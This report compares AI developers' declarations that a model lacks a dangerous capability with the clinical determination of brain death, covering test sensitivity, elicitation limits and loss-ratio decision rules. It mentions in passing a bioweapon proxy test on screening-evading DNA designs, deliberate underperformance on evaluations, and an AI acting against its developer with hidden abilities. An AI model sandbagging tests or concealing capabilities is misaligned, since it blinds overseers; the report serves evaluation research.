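# Declaring a dangerous AI capability absent: unequal error costs and the comparison with brain death

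## What it means to declare something absent

Brain death is death that physicians determine from the permanent loss of brain function in a patient whose heart and lungs still work with mechanical help. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Declaring that a patient's brain no longer functions is similar to declaring that a model falls short of the threshold, because both decisions rely heavily on tests that looked for brain function or dangerous ability and did not find it.

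American physicians declare brain death under a guideline that four medical societies issued in 2023, and *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) still bases its teaching on it. David Greer, who co-wrote the guideline, said in the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023) that the term means clinicians "cannot observe or elicit any clinical signs of brain function." The patient must also have a catastrophic brain injury and no possibility of recovery. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* cites an estimate that about 2% of hospital deaths meet these criteria. Brain death is legal death, so declaring it changes physicians' obligations to the patient. Before the declaration, they need consent for treatment. Afterwards, they can withdraw life support and,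 if the patient is eligible, retrieve organs for transplant, as *Ancillary testing for diagnosis of brain death* (Chassé, Glen and colleagues, 2013) explains.

The AI company Anthropic declared a dangerous capability absent on September 1, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold." CB-2 is Anthropic's label for the ability to stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The company cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and habit of making mistakes that take expertise to catch. It also said it was somewhat uncertain about this conclusion.

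Such declarations are now routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in the same month Anthropic declared Claude Opus 5 below its threshold for automated AI research. Each declaration covers particular models, and developers replace models quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models ten weeks after the 5.1 release. If a model does reach a High threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before deploying it. At the next level, "Critical," the company also needs safeguards during development.

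### The two errors and their names

A physician or a developer can go wrong by declaring absence too readily or by withholding the declaration when it was due. For brain death the possibilities are these:

| | Brain function is present | Brain function has ceased |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician declares brain death** | False negative: the physician declares a living patient dead | Correct declaration |
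| **Physician does not declare brain death** | Correct: care continues | False positive: staff go on treating a dead patient as alive |

For an AI model they look like this:

| | Dangerous capability is present | Dangerous capability is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer declares the model below the threshold** | False negative: the model goes without safeguards that it needs | Correct declaration |
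| **Developer treats the model as having the capability** | Correct: stronger safeguards apply | False positive: the developer restricts a model without need |

The medical literature uses these terms the other way round. Doctors test for brain death, so a "positive" result means that the patient is dead, and a false positive is a living patient whom the test identifies as dead. Chassé and colleagues define the terms this way, and Lewis, Kirschen and Badenes (2023) follow the same usage in *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria around the world* when they write that public trust depends on preventing false positive determinations. AI evaluators test for the capability, so a positive result means that it is present. From here on, this report applies the AI usage to both fields. A false negative means declaring a brain function or a capability absent when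 it is present, and a false positive means declaring it present when it is absent.

Sensitivity and specificity, two measures of a test's accuracy, swap when false positives and false negatives do. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the function or capability in which the test detects it. Specificity is the share of cases without it in which the test correctly finds nothing. Suppose evaluators tested 100 models with a given capability and detected it in 90. The test's sensitivity would be 90%, and the other ten results would be false negatives. If the same test wrongly detected the capability in five of 100 models that lacked it, its specificity would be 95%.

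Chassé and colleagues call specificity the most important figure for a brain death test, because nobody wants to declare someone dead who is not. In the terms defined above, that figure is sensitivity. The same translation applies to *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing*, a critique of the 2023 guideline. It objects that blood-flow scans have a specificity below 100%, meaning that a scan can indicate brain death in a patient who is not brain-dead.

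Calculating either measure requires knowing the right answer for each case in the sample, which is a problem in both fields. Chassé and colleagues note that even the accepted reference tests for brain death had never been rigorously evaluated. Scans still detected blood flow in a small proportion of patients whom physicians had diagnosed as brain-dead at the bedside. This could mean that the criteria for reading the scans were inaccurate or, more worryingly, that patients with some remaining flow had met the bedside criteria. To measure the sensitivity of an AI evaluation, testers need a model known to have the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Sensitivity, which matters most for a declaration of absence, is therefore usually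 unreported.

### How developers test for a dangerous capability

In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer chooses a proxy task for a threat, scores a model on it, and uses the score to make a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company defines tasks that represent the ability to cause harm, chooses a score on them that corresponds to the capability threshold, and tests whether its models can reach that score. One of the tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is an example.

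The first step is to specify the threat, because an impressive skill may be harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The threat here, which Anthropic labels CB-1, is that someone with a basic scientific education uses a model to obtain a known biological weapon. One constraint on that path is that companies that make custom DNA screen their customers' orders.

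Testers cannot stage the real crime, so they use a safer substitute called a proxy task. In this case the biosecurity organization SecureBio devised a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into dangerous viruses and also get past the screening. A proxy can differ greatly from the real task. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. A developer that used only written protocols as its proxy would have been more worried than one that used only bench work.

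An automatic grader checked Mythos 5.1's designs for ten pathogens against five criteria. The designs met all five for one pathogen, while Anthropic had set its lower alarm level at meeting all five for all ten. Any such score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A capable model still scores badly if it refuses to answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, advises testers to check whether a low score reflects low ability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. For the same reason, Anthropic took several of its scores in this area from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards.

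The decision is a judgment based on more than one score. Mythos 5.1 did not reach the alarm level on the DNA test, but it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic also doubts the DNA test because its grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The company concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, and it applies the corresponding protections.

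### Four statements about a failed test

After a failed test, people may conclude that testers did not observe the capability, that the model is below a threshold, that nobody can elicit the capability, or that the capability is absent. An old result shows that testers can fail to observe a capability that a model has. The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 included programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the memory set aside for it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, since replaced, exploited only 5% of these flaws. Google security researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools through which a model works. It exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

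"Not observed" describes what happened in a test. Testers did not at first observe GPT-4 Turbo exploiting most of the flaws, and that remains true whatever anyone found later. The statement is as much about the test as about the model. Kaur makes this point about evaluations generally, noting that a change in the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the result even though the model stays the same.

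A model is "below a threshold" when its result is lower than a level that people have chosen. If a developer had set the threshold at 50%, GPT-4 Turbo would have been below it with the original tools and above it with the new ones. A model below a threshold may also have plenty of the ability in question. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, a level at which it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because that threshold concerns replacing world-leading specialists. The criteria for brain death have no such intermediate level, since a patient who shows any brain or brainstem function does not meet them.

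"Cannot be elicited" is a much stronger claim, since it covers methods that nobody has tried yet. Anyone who had said it of GPT-4 Turbo after the first test would have been wrong. In practice, people usually make the narrower claim that attackers of a certain kind will not elicit the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle support this claim if they are better at elicitation than the attackers, but doubt that current evaluations come close. Shah and colleagues likewise call it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model because its developer could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort.

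"Absent" is a claim about the model itself, regardless of who or what is using it. The difference between "absent" and "cannot be elicited" matters little for misuse by people, because a human attacker can't use an ability that no human can draw out. But Barnett and Thiergart also consider an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, and such a system might use abilities that no tester had managed to find. A developer can rule out that danger by pointing to a lack of ability only if the capability is absent.

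Developers can also decline to declare a capability either absent or present. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" in cybersecurity. This acknowledged the limits of the evidence and left open whether the model had the capability. By September 3 the company had decided, and its *Safety overview* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

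### Why a success proves more than a failure

Declaring a capability absent means claiming that there is no way to get the model to perform the task. A failed test rules out only the way the testers tried, whereas a single success is enough to show that the capability is present. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that a completed task "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that failures set no upper limit on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance.

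"Conclusively" is a little strong. A success proves that the model can do the task in the test if the grading is sound, and Anthropic's doubts about the DNA test show that the grading may not be. Physicians have a similar problem when a patient moves, because a spinal reflex can still move a limb after the brain has stopped functioning. Lewis and colleagues warn that it takes expertise to tell such a reflex from a response of the brain. So a positive sign needs checking too, but a finite check can settle what caused it.

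A missing sign is harder to interpret, because a living brain can fail to respond for many reasons. Lewis and colleagues list botulism and snake bite among the conditions that mimic brain death, and add that cold or sedation can suppress the responses that physicians test. Experts can disagree even after many negative results. Doctors diagnosed Jahi McMath as brain-dead in 2013, after which four recordings detected no electrical activity in her brain and a scan detected no blood flow. The neurologist Alan Shewmon maintains that McMath later regained minimal consciousness and had never been brain-dead, because blood flow too small to detect had kept her brain alive. *When does life end?* reports Shewmon's view, which is contested, and adds that nobody has proved beyond doubt that consciousness ever returned after a diagnosis of brain death.

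Failed tests can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. Kaur objects to the wider view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and argues that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm would be common if it occurred at all. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Kaur's favorable result is about how often a model produces harmful output under a given procedure. Kaur also finds that a failed test barely changes the odds that a model could produce a rare output under any procedure at all, however many prompts the testers use.

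## How doctors establish that brain function has ceased

American physicians follow a set sequence to declare brain death, and much of it comes before they test any reflexes. *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Guideline* (Greer, Kirschen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current sequence and merges the previously separate rules for adults and children. Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists the guideline's recommendations, each graded from A, the strongest, to C. Physicians start by finding out why the brain would have stopped functioning and whether anything else could be suppressing its responses, because a living brain can also fail to respond.

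### Before the examination

Before doctors begin a brain death evaluation, the patient must have a catastrophic, permanent brain injury of a kind known to cause brain death, and a brain scan should be consistent with that injury. If a patient is in a coma, does not breathe on their own and has no brainstem reflexes, but the cause is unknown, doctors should investigate further instead of starting the evaluation. They also must not start it if the patient shows any sign of consciousness, has any brainstem reflex or takes any breath on their own.

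Physicians next rule out conditions that can make a living patient look brain-dead. Cold is one, so the patient's core temperature must be at least 36°C. If it has been at or below 35.5°C, physicians should wait at least 24 hours after rewarming. Low blood pressure is another, so adults need a systolic pressure of at least 100 mm Hg and a mean pressure of at least 75 mm Hg.

Sedatives take more calculation. If physicians cannot measure how much of a drug remains in the blood, they must wait at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the remaining drug, so about 3% is left after five. The American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline* (2023) lists half-lives in a supplementary table. The sedative midazolam has a half-life of about three hours in adults, which means a wait of 15 hours, but old age or obesity can double that. For phenobarbital,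 an antiseizure drug with a half-life of about 79 hours, the wait would be more than 16 days. Physicians must wait even longer if the patient's kidneys or liver are failing. Blood alcohol must be no higher than 80 mg per deciliter, the legal driving limit in most American states.

Physicians must also correct severe disturbances in blood chemistry. The Academy's table lists, for example, sodium below 130 or above 160 mmol per liter and glucose below 70 or above 300 mg per deciliter. According to a note beneath the table, the exact values are uncertain and are "practical thresholds based on consensus only."

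Hospital staff often give critically ill patients drugs that paralyze the muscles, and a paralyzed patient cannot move even when awake. To rule out paralysis from these drugs, a physician can apply four small electrical pulses to a nerve and watch for the muscle to twitch, or tap a tendon and check for a reflex. A response to either test shows that the muscles could move if they received a signal from the brain.

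The list is so long because other conditions can look like brain death. Doctors have described patients who appeared brain-dead as Guillain-Barré syndrome progressed, a condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain. In a published case of organophosphate poisoning, the pupils were constricted, whereas brain death leaves them mid-sized or wide. The American Academy of Neurology therefore treats pupils narrower than 2 mm as a sign of possible intoxication or of locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious patient is almost completely paralyzed. In the current British code, *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges (2025) adds severe thyroid deficiency, which can cause a deep coma. It also warns that correcting very low sodium too quickly can cause a coma that may be reversible.

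Physicians then have to be sure that the loss of function will last. After an injury from lack of oxygen, such as a cardiac arrest, they should wait at least 24 hours before evaluating anyone aged two or older. For younger children, the wait is at least 48 hours after any acute brain injury. In other cases, the guideline sets no fixed time, but physicians must wait long enough to rule out recovery, and how long that takes depends on the injury. Physicians cannot declare brain death in infants younger than 37 weeks, counted from the start of gestation.

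### The examination and the apnea test

The examiner shouts the patient's name, claps, and presses hard on the jaw joints, the ridge above each eye, the breastbone and all four limbs. To test reflexes, the examiner then shines a bright light into each eye, touches each cornea with a cotton swab, and turns the head briskly to see whether the eyes move. The examiner also runs at least 50 ml of ice water into each ear canal over a minute or more, waiting five minutes between ears. Cold water makes the eyes drift if the brainstem is working. A suction tube in the throat and windpipe should produce no gag or cough. Infants under six months must also show no sucking or rooting reflex. Any response from the brain means the patient does not meet the criteria.

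Movements that originate in the spinal cord do not count as signs of brain function. The Academy lists more than a dozen, among them a lone raised thumb, the head turning from side to side, and both arms lifting toward the chest, which doctors call the Lazarus sign. An examiner who is unsure whether a movement comes from the spinal cord should order an ancillary test for blood flow in the brain.

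Adults need one examination. A second clinician may repeat it, but Guideline Central gives this option a grade of only C. Children need two examinations, done independently by different clinicians at least 12 hours apart. Lewis and colleagues explain that the very young require extra caution because an infant's brainstem may withstand lack of oxygen better than an older child's, and the soft gaps in an infant's skull can change how pressure builds inside it.

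The examiner must be a trained attending physician with hospital credentials, or a nurse practitioner or similar clinician where the law and the hospital allow it. A trainee may examine the patient only if an attending physician is at the bedside throughout. Nobody involved in recovering organs may take part in the evaluation. Some states add conditions. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that Florida, New Jersey and Virginia require a specialist in neurology or critical care.

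The last step is the apnea test, which shows whether the patient can still breathe unaided. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood normally makes the brainstem trigger a breath, so the physician lets the carbon dioxide level rise and watches for a breath.

1. The physician adjusts the ventilator until the carbon dioxide pressure in the patient's arterial blood is normal (35 to 45 mm Hg) and its pH is between 7.35 and 7.45. The patient receives pure oxygen for at least ten minutes.
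2. The physician stops the ventilator's breaths but keeps oxygen flowing into the lungs, and watches the bare chest and abdomen.
3. After eight to ten minutes the physician takes a blood sample. Carbon dioxide rises by 2 to 3 mm Hg a minute, so a rise of 20 takes roughly seven to ten minutes.
4. The result is consistent with brain death if the patient has not tried to breathe, carbon dioxide is at least 60 mm Hg and at least 20 above its starting level, and pH is below 7.30.

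The two carbon dioxide thresholds ensure that the stimulus was strong enough for a failure to breathe to count as evidence that brain function has ceased. *The effect of incorporating an arterial pH target during apnea test* records that the United States used to accept either one. A patient who went from 45 to 61 mm Hg without breathing would have met the earlier standard but would not meet the current one, because the rise is only 16. People with chronic lung disease may have high carbon dioxide normally and need even more to trigger a breath, so physicians measure the rise of 20 from the patient's usual level. If nobody knows that level, the patient also needs an ancillary test.

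Adults have one apnea test, and children have one after each examination. If the patient takes a single breath, the test ends and the patient does not meet the criteria. Physicians must also stop if an adult's blood pressure falls below the limits given earlier, if oxygen saturation keeps falling below 85%, or if the heart rhythm becomes dangerously unstable. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* cites critics who point out that the test can raise the pressure inside the skull and worsen the injury of a patient who is still alive. The test's defenders consider it safe when physicians perform it properly. If the patient does not breathe and the blood results meet the criteria, the official time of death is when the laboratory reports those results.

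### When physicians need an ancillary test

Many people assume that doctors confirm brain death with a scan or a recording of brain waves. Under the US guideline most patients need neither. Guideline Central gives four circumstances in which clinicians should use an ancillary test:

- Injuries or abnormalities prevent an accurate examination, such as broken eye sockets or damage to the spinal cord in the neck.
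- The apnea test is too dangerous to perform or complete, or its result is unclear because nobody knows the patient's usual carbon dioxide level.
- The examiner cannot interpret a finding, such as a limb movement that may or may not come from the spinal cord.
- The patient has a metabolic disturbance that physicians cannot correct.

Even when a scan is allowed, physicians must first complete as much of the examination and apnea test as they can. They must not order a scan to get around hypothermia or heavy sedation. They also must not order one after seeing a sign of brain activity, because that sign already shows that brain function has not ceased.

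In practice, doctors apply these standards less strictly. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a survey by Braksick and colleagues of physicians at academic medical centers, who used ancillary tests in 30.3% of evaluations. Some wanted more certainty or feared being sued, and others believed their hospital required the test. More worryingly, 28.3% reported ordering a test to confirm death after a patient had breathed during the apnea test.

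The guideline accepts three kinds of test: X-ray imaging of the four arteries that supply the brain, scans that track a radioactive tracer, and, in adults only, ultrasound of the brain's arteries. It rejects CT angiography, MRI, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity.

The American Academy of Neurology publishes accuracy figures for these tests. Converted to the terms used here, they give a sensitivity of 100% for four-artery imaging, 98% for ultrasound, and only 56% for radionuclide angiography, one of the tracer methods. A test with 56% sensitivity would wrongly indicate brain death in 44 of 100 patients who were not brain-dead. The Academy warns that the studies behind the 100% figure covered only patients whom physicians had already declared brain-dead. Those studies therefore cannot show how often the test would miss a living brain.

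### How British rules differ

In the United Kingdom, the code of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Under the code, the permanent end of brainstem function is sufficient for both losses. British doctors use these criteria for about 1,500 patients a year.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
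|---|---|---|
| **What must have ceased** | By law, all functions of the entire brain | Brainstem function |
| **Examinations of an adult** | One, with an optional second | Two full sets, each by two doctors |
| **Wait before testing an adult** | 24 hours after lack of oxygen; otherwise long enough to exclude recovery | 24 hours after lack of oxygen; otherwise at least 6 hours after the last reflex or breath |
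| **Apnea test** | Carbon dioxide of 60 mm Hg or more, up by at least 20; pH below 7.30 | Carbon dioxide of 8.0 kPa (60 mm Hg) or more, up by at least 2.7 kPa (20 mm Hg); pH below 7.3 |
| **Sedation that doctors cannot rule out** | Physicians must not use an ancillary test to get around heavy sedation | Doctors must add an ancillary test |
| **CT angiography** | Not accepted | Accepted for adults |

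The apnea criteria are now almost identical. In 2016, *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors* still listed minimum carbon dioxide pressures of 50 mm Hg in Britain, 55 in Brazil and 60 in the United States. The British code differs most in requiring two sets of tests, although the second can follow soon after the first. The same two doctors may perform both sets, and at least one must be a consultant, or senior specialist, according to FICM (2024), the British intensive care faculty. From the age of two, children undergo the same bedside tests as adults. For younger children, Gardiner (2024), in *New Testing Form*, lists a 24-hour wait before testing, another 24 hours between the two sets, and no ancillary tests.

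Some differences between British and American practice arise because the two countries define brain death differently. An injury confined to the brainstem and the area around it can satisfy the British code, though the code recommends an MRI scan first. Under the American guideline, physicians should make sure that the upper brain has also suffered catastrophic injury. A patient with a destroyed brainstem and a largely intact upper brain could therefore be declared dead in Britain but not in the United States.

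Other differences have no such explanation. If surgeons have removed part of the skull to let the brain swell, the British code recommends an ancillary test, but the American guideline advises against ordering one for that reason alone. The British code also supports using CT angiography, unlike the American guideline, and the Intensive Care Society of Ireland's *Brain Death Guideline* (2025) includes instructions for using it. These expert groups read much the same literature and reached opposite rules, so the literature probably does not settle these questions.

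### The evidence behind the rules

The American Academy of Neurology, which sponsored the American guideline, said that high-quality evidence was lacking and that the experts had therefore used "an evidence-informed consensus process." The panel had 20 members, according to MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released*, and voted on 85 recommendations by a modified Delphi method, in which members vote in rounds and revise the wording in between. An A grade does not mean that a clinical trial supports the recommendation. The problem dates back to the original criteria, which a Harvard committee proposed in 1968. The committee said that the criteria rested on empirical knowledge, but *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* notes that the committee offered no further evidence for this.

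The main evidence for the criteria is that hardly anyone has recovered after meeting them. Reviewers who examined published cases of temporarily absent reflexes found that none of the patients had undergone a complete examination under the Academy's rules. Most reports showed at least one departure from the protocol, such as the constricted pupils in the poisoning case. This is a reasonable defense, because a physician who skips a required check has not tested the criteria.

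Explaining survivors as misdiagnoses can become circular. Shewmon's *False-Positive Diagnosis of Brain Death Following the Pediatric Guidelines* (2017) quotes the earlier pediatric guidelines' lead author as saying that reports of survivors "are the result of diagnostic error." If every survivor is treated as proof of a mistake, no survivor can count as evidence against the criteria. Shewmon, the neurologist who disputes Jahi McMath's diagnosis, presents a case in which physicians followed the pediatric guidelines, and cites another that Joffe and colleagues reported under Canadian rules.

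Until 2023 the Academy maintained that nobody had regained neurological function after being declared brain-dead under its criteria. That year, according to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, it conceded two misdiagnoses. Greer also said that year that "people do not recover from brain death." This is consistent with the two misdiagnoses, because a patient who regains brain function was by definition not brain-dead. For the same reason, Greer's statement is not evidence of how often physicians wrongly declare brain death.

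### The dispute over the hypothalamus

Critics also argue that the tests can miss remaining brain function even when physicians follow every step. *Defining Death Anew* quotes the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, under which a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem." All fifty states have adopted some version of it. The bedside tests check responsiveness, brainstem reflexes and breathing, but not the function of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that controls several hormones.

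The hypothalamus produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without it, a patient produces large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. A patient who meets all the criteria for brain death but keeps a normal balance of water and salt may therefore have a working hypothalamus. Under the 2023 guideline, physicians can still declare such a patient dead.

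Nair-Collins and Miller (2019), in *False Positives in the Diagnosis of Brain Death*, conclude that the tests routinely err. Their title uses "false positive" in the medical sense, and this report calls the same error a false negative. They argue that many patients diagnosed as brain dead are legally alive, because the law requires all brain functions to have ceased and these patients' brains still control the body's water.

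It is uncertain how many patients declared brain dead keep some function in the hypothalamus. Nair-Collins and Joffe pooled 37 studies covering 2,546 patients who had met accepted criteria for brain death, and found diabetes insipidus in only half of them. Varelas and colleagues objected that failing kidneys can hide the condition. Among 101 patients with normal kidney function, they found it in 78, leaving 23% with apparently normal control of water. Other estimates run from 9% to 90%. Even at 9%, doctors would often be declaring death in patients who do not meet the law's definition of it.

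A working hypothalamus also needs blood. If blood still reaches it, some may be reaching other parts of the brain that the bedside tests do not examine. Shewmon's explanation of the McMath case depends on this possibility.

In 2019 the Academy replied that preserved hormonal function "is not inconsistent with the whole brain standard of death," a statement that Nair-Collins and Miller call a logical contradiction. The Academy has also reasoned that these patients are beyond recovery and that their organs would fail without support. Some defenders of its position say that only functions a clinician can observe at the bedside count. Others suggest that dead cells are merely leaking stored vasopressin. Critics answer that the body clears half of any vasopressin within about 18 minutes, so an uncontrolled leak is unlikely to keep the water balance steady.

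The critics are right about the wording of the law, since the hypothalamus is part of the brain and the statute makes no exception for it. But their argument does not show that these patients are conscious or could become conscious. The British code avoids the conflict by stating that some neurological functions may continue after death. If American and British physicians both declared a patient dead when only the hypothalamus still worked, the American declaration would be a false negative and the British one would be correct. An error rate for brain death therefore means little until someone specifies which functions must be absent.

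Reform of the American law has stalled. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, prepared a revision that would have written the Academy's position into the statute. Physicians, ethicists and lawyers raised various objections, and the commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023. Medical bodies have gone ahead without a revised law. The Indiana State Medical Association (ISMA) repealed its older policies and adopted the 2023 guideline, as its *New definition of brain death adopted* reports. Nevada had already made the Academy's guidelines the accepted medical standard by statute.

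### Why nobody knows the error rate

For families, the most frightening false negative would be declaring death in a patient who could have regained consciousness. Nobody knows how often this happens, because after the declaration staff usually withdraw the ventilator or surgeons remove organs for transplant. Either way, the heart stops even if the declaration was wrong. The Academy's position, as summarized by NEJM Clinician, is that American clinicians outside New Jersey have no legal duty to continue organ support after declaring death. New Jersey is the exception because it exempts patients with religious objections to brain death. McMath's family moved her there from California, and Shewmon could dispute the diagnosis years later only because she was still on a ventilator.

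Withdrawing support after a declaration can hide errors. Suppose that one British declaration in 1,000 is wrong, and that hospitals continue support for 1% of patients after the declaration. The 1,500 declarations each year would include one or two errors, but a wrongly declared patient would stay on support only about once in 67 years. Doctors could work for a whole career without seeing a mistake, so their experience would not show that there were none. An AI developer's mistake is easier to discover because the model still exists after the declaration. Project Naptime, for example, retested GPT-4 Turbo and found an ability that earlier testers had missed.

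Researchers can test examiners on a simulated patient whose condition they control. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes how Hocker and colleagues gave trainees in neurology and critical care a mannequin that breathed during the apnea test. Only 43.8% noticed the breathing, and only 39% had considered whether drugs or alcohol might explain the coma. The participants were still in training, and a mannequin's breaths may be harder to see than a person's. But in Braksick and colleagues' survey of physicians who had carried out real evaluations, only a quarter reported following the Academy's guidelines, and about one in ten had not completed the apnea test.

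## How the cost of each error sets the evidence required

Neither a bedside examination nor an AI evaluation can rule out a false negative, so physicians and developers have to accept some chance of one. How much they should accept depends on how much harm each type of error would do. If missing a dangerous capability would do 1,000 times as much harm as restricting a harmless model, a developer should declare the capability absent only when it is at least 1,000 times as likely to be absent as present.

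### The loss-ratio rule

The rule comes from comparing expected costs. Declaring a capability absent risks a false negative, and treating it as present risks a false positive, so declaring absence is the better choice when

*probability of presence × cost of a false negative ≤ probability of absence × cost of a false positive*

The odds of presence are the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. In these terms, the developer should declare absence only if

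*odds of presence ≤ 1/L*

With L at 1,000, the odds must be no higher than 0.001, which is a probability of just under 0.1%.

A test result changes the odds by multiplying them by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the capability is present, divided by how probable it is if the capability is absent. For a null result this equals (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. If the odds before the test were O, a null result justifies a declaration of absence only if

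*likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O)*

Kaur applied this rule to AI evaluations in July 2026, defining L as the cost of deploying an unsafe model relative to that of an unnecessary delay. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same rule for factories, where an engineer approves a manufacturing process only if the probability that it falls short of the required standard is below a set limit.

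In medicine, the rule goes back to a version that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. It tells a doctor when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses from it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. A sick patient left untreated misses out on B, so B is the cost of a false negative, H is the cost of a false positive, and the threshold expressed as odds is H/B, or 1/L.

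Pauker and Kassirer's B covers only the part of the disease's damage that treatment would prevent. Likewise, L, the cost of missing a dangerous capability, is only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If the safeguards would stop only half of the misuse, L is half what it would be if they stopped all of it. Weak safeguards therefore lower the standard of evidence, because a declaration that removes them changes little. A developer with weak safeguards needs better ones, or should consider not releasing the model.

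Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the event that treatment should prevent, so the chance of that event can be counted in both the probability and the harm. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake with the chance that someone would misuse a capability. That chance belongs in the expected harm of a false negative and should not also lower the probability that the model has the capability.

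### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a certain capability. L is 1,000, and the available test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 models in this position, the results would on average be:

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Test detects the capability** | 90 | 90 |
| **Clear result** | 10 | 810 |

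After a clear result, the odds that the capability is present are 10 to 810, or about 0.012. That is a ninth of the starting odds of 0.111, but still 12 times the permitted 0.001. Declaring the capability absent in all 820 models with clear results would produce ten false negatives, which do as much damage as 10,000 false positives. Restricting all 820 would do less damage, because it would produce only 810 false positives.

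Better specificity would hardly help. Even if the test never raised a false alarm, the odds that the capability is present after a clear result would be 10 to 900, or 0.011. Sensitivity would have to rise to about 99.2% for a single clear result to be enough.

The developer in this example should apply safeguards whatever the test result, so it could have decided without running the test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for such decisions. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision. With the numbers here, and ignoring the cost of the test itself, that range runs from a prior probability of about 0.01% to about 0.9%.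 At a prior of 10%, the test is useful only in combination with other evidence.

This helps explain why so much of the work in declaring brain death comes before the examination. By confirming a catastrophic injury and ruling out drugs and hypothermia as causes, physicians lower the odds that the brain still functions, so they need less evidence from the examination. A weak test adds little by comparison. Even with perfect specificity, radionuclide angiography, which has a sensitivity of 56%, would only reduce the odds of remaining function to 44% of their earlier value.

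Doctors seldom use the formula in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those clinicians act on. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi add, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, that people understand probabilities poorly and find it hard to put values on outcomes. But Pauker and Kassirer held that the method can work without exact values, because a doctor can vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. In the worked example, a clear result is insufficient for any L above 81, so people who disagree about whether L is 500 or 5,000 should still reach the same decision.

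### Fixing the miss rate first

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a different approach, which needs no prior probability. An evaluator first decides which error is worse and sets a limit on how often a test may make it. The evaluator then chooses the test within that limit that makes the other error least often. For a declaration of absence, the limit would apply to the miss rate, the share of capable models that the test fails to detect.

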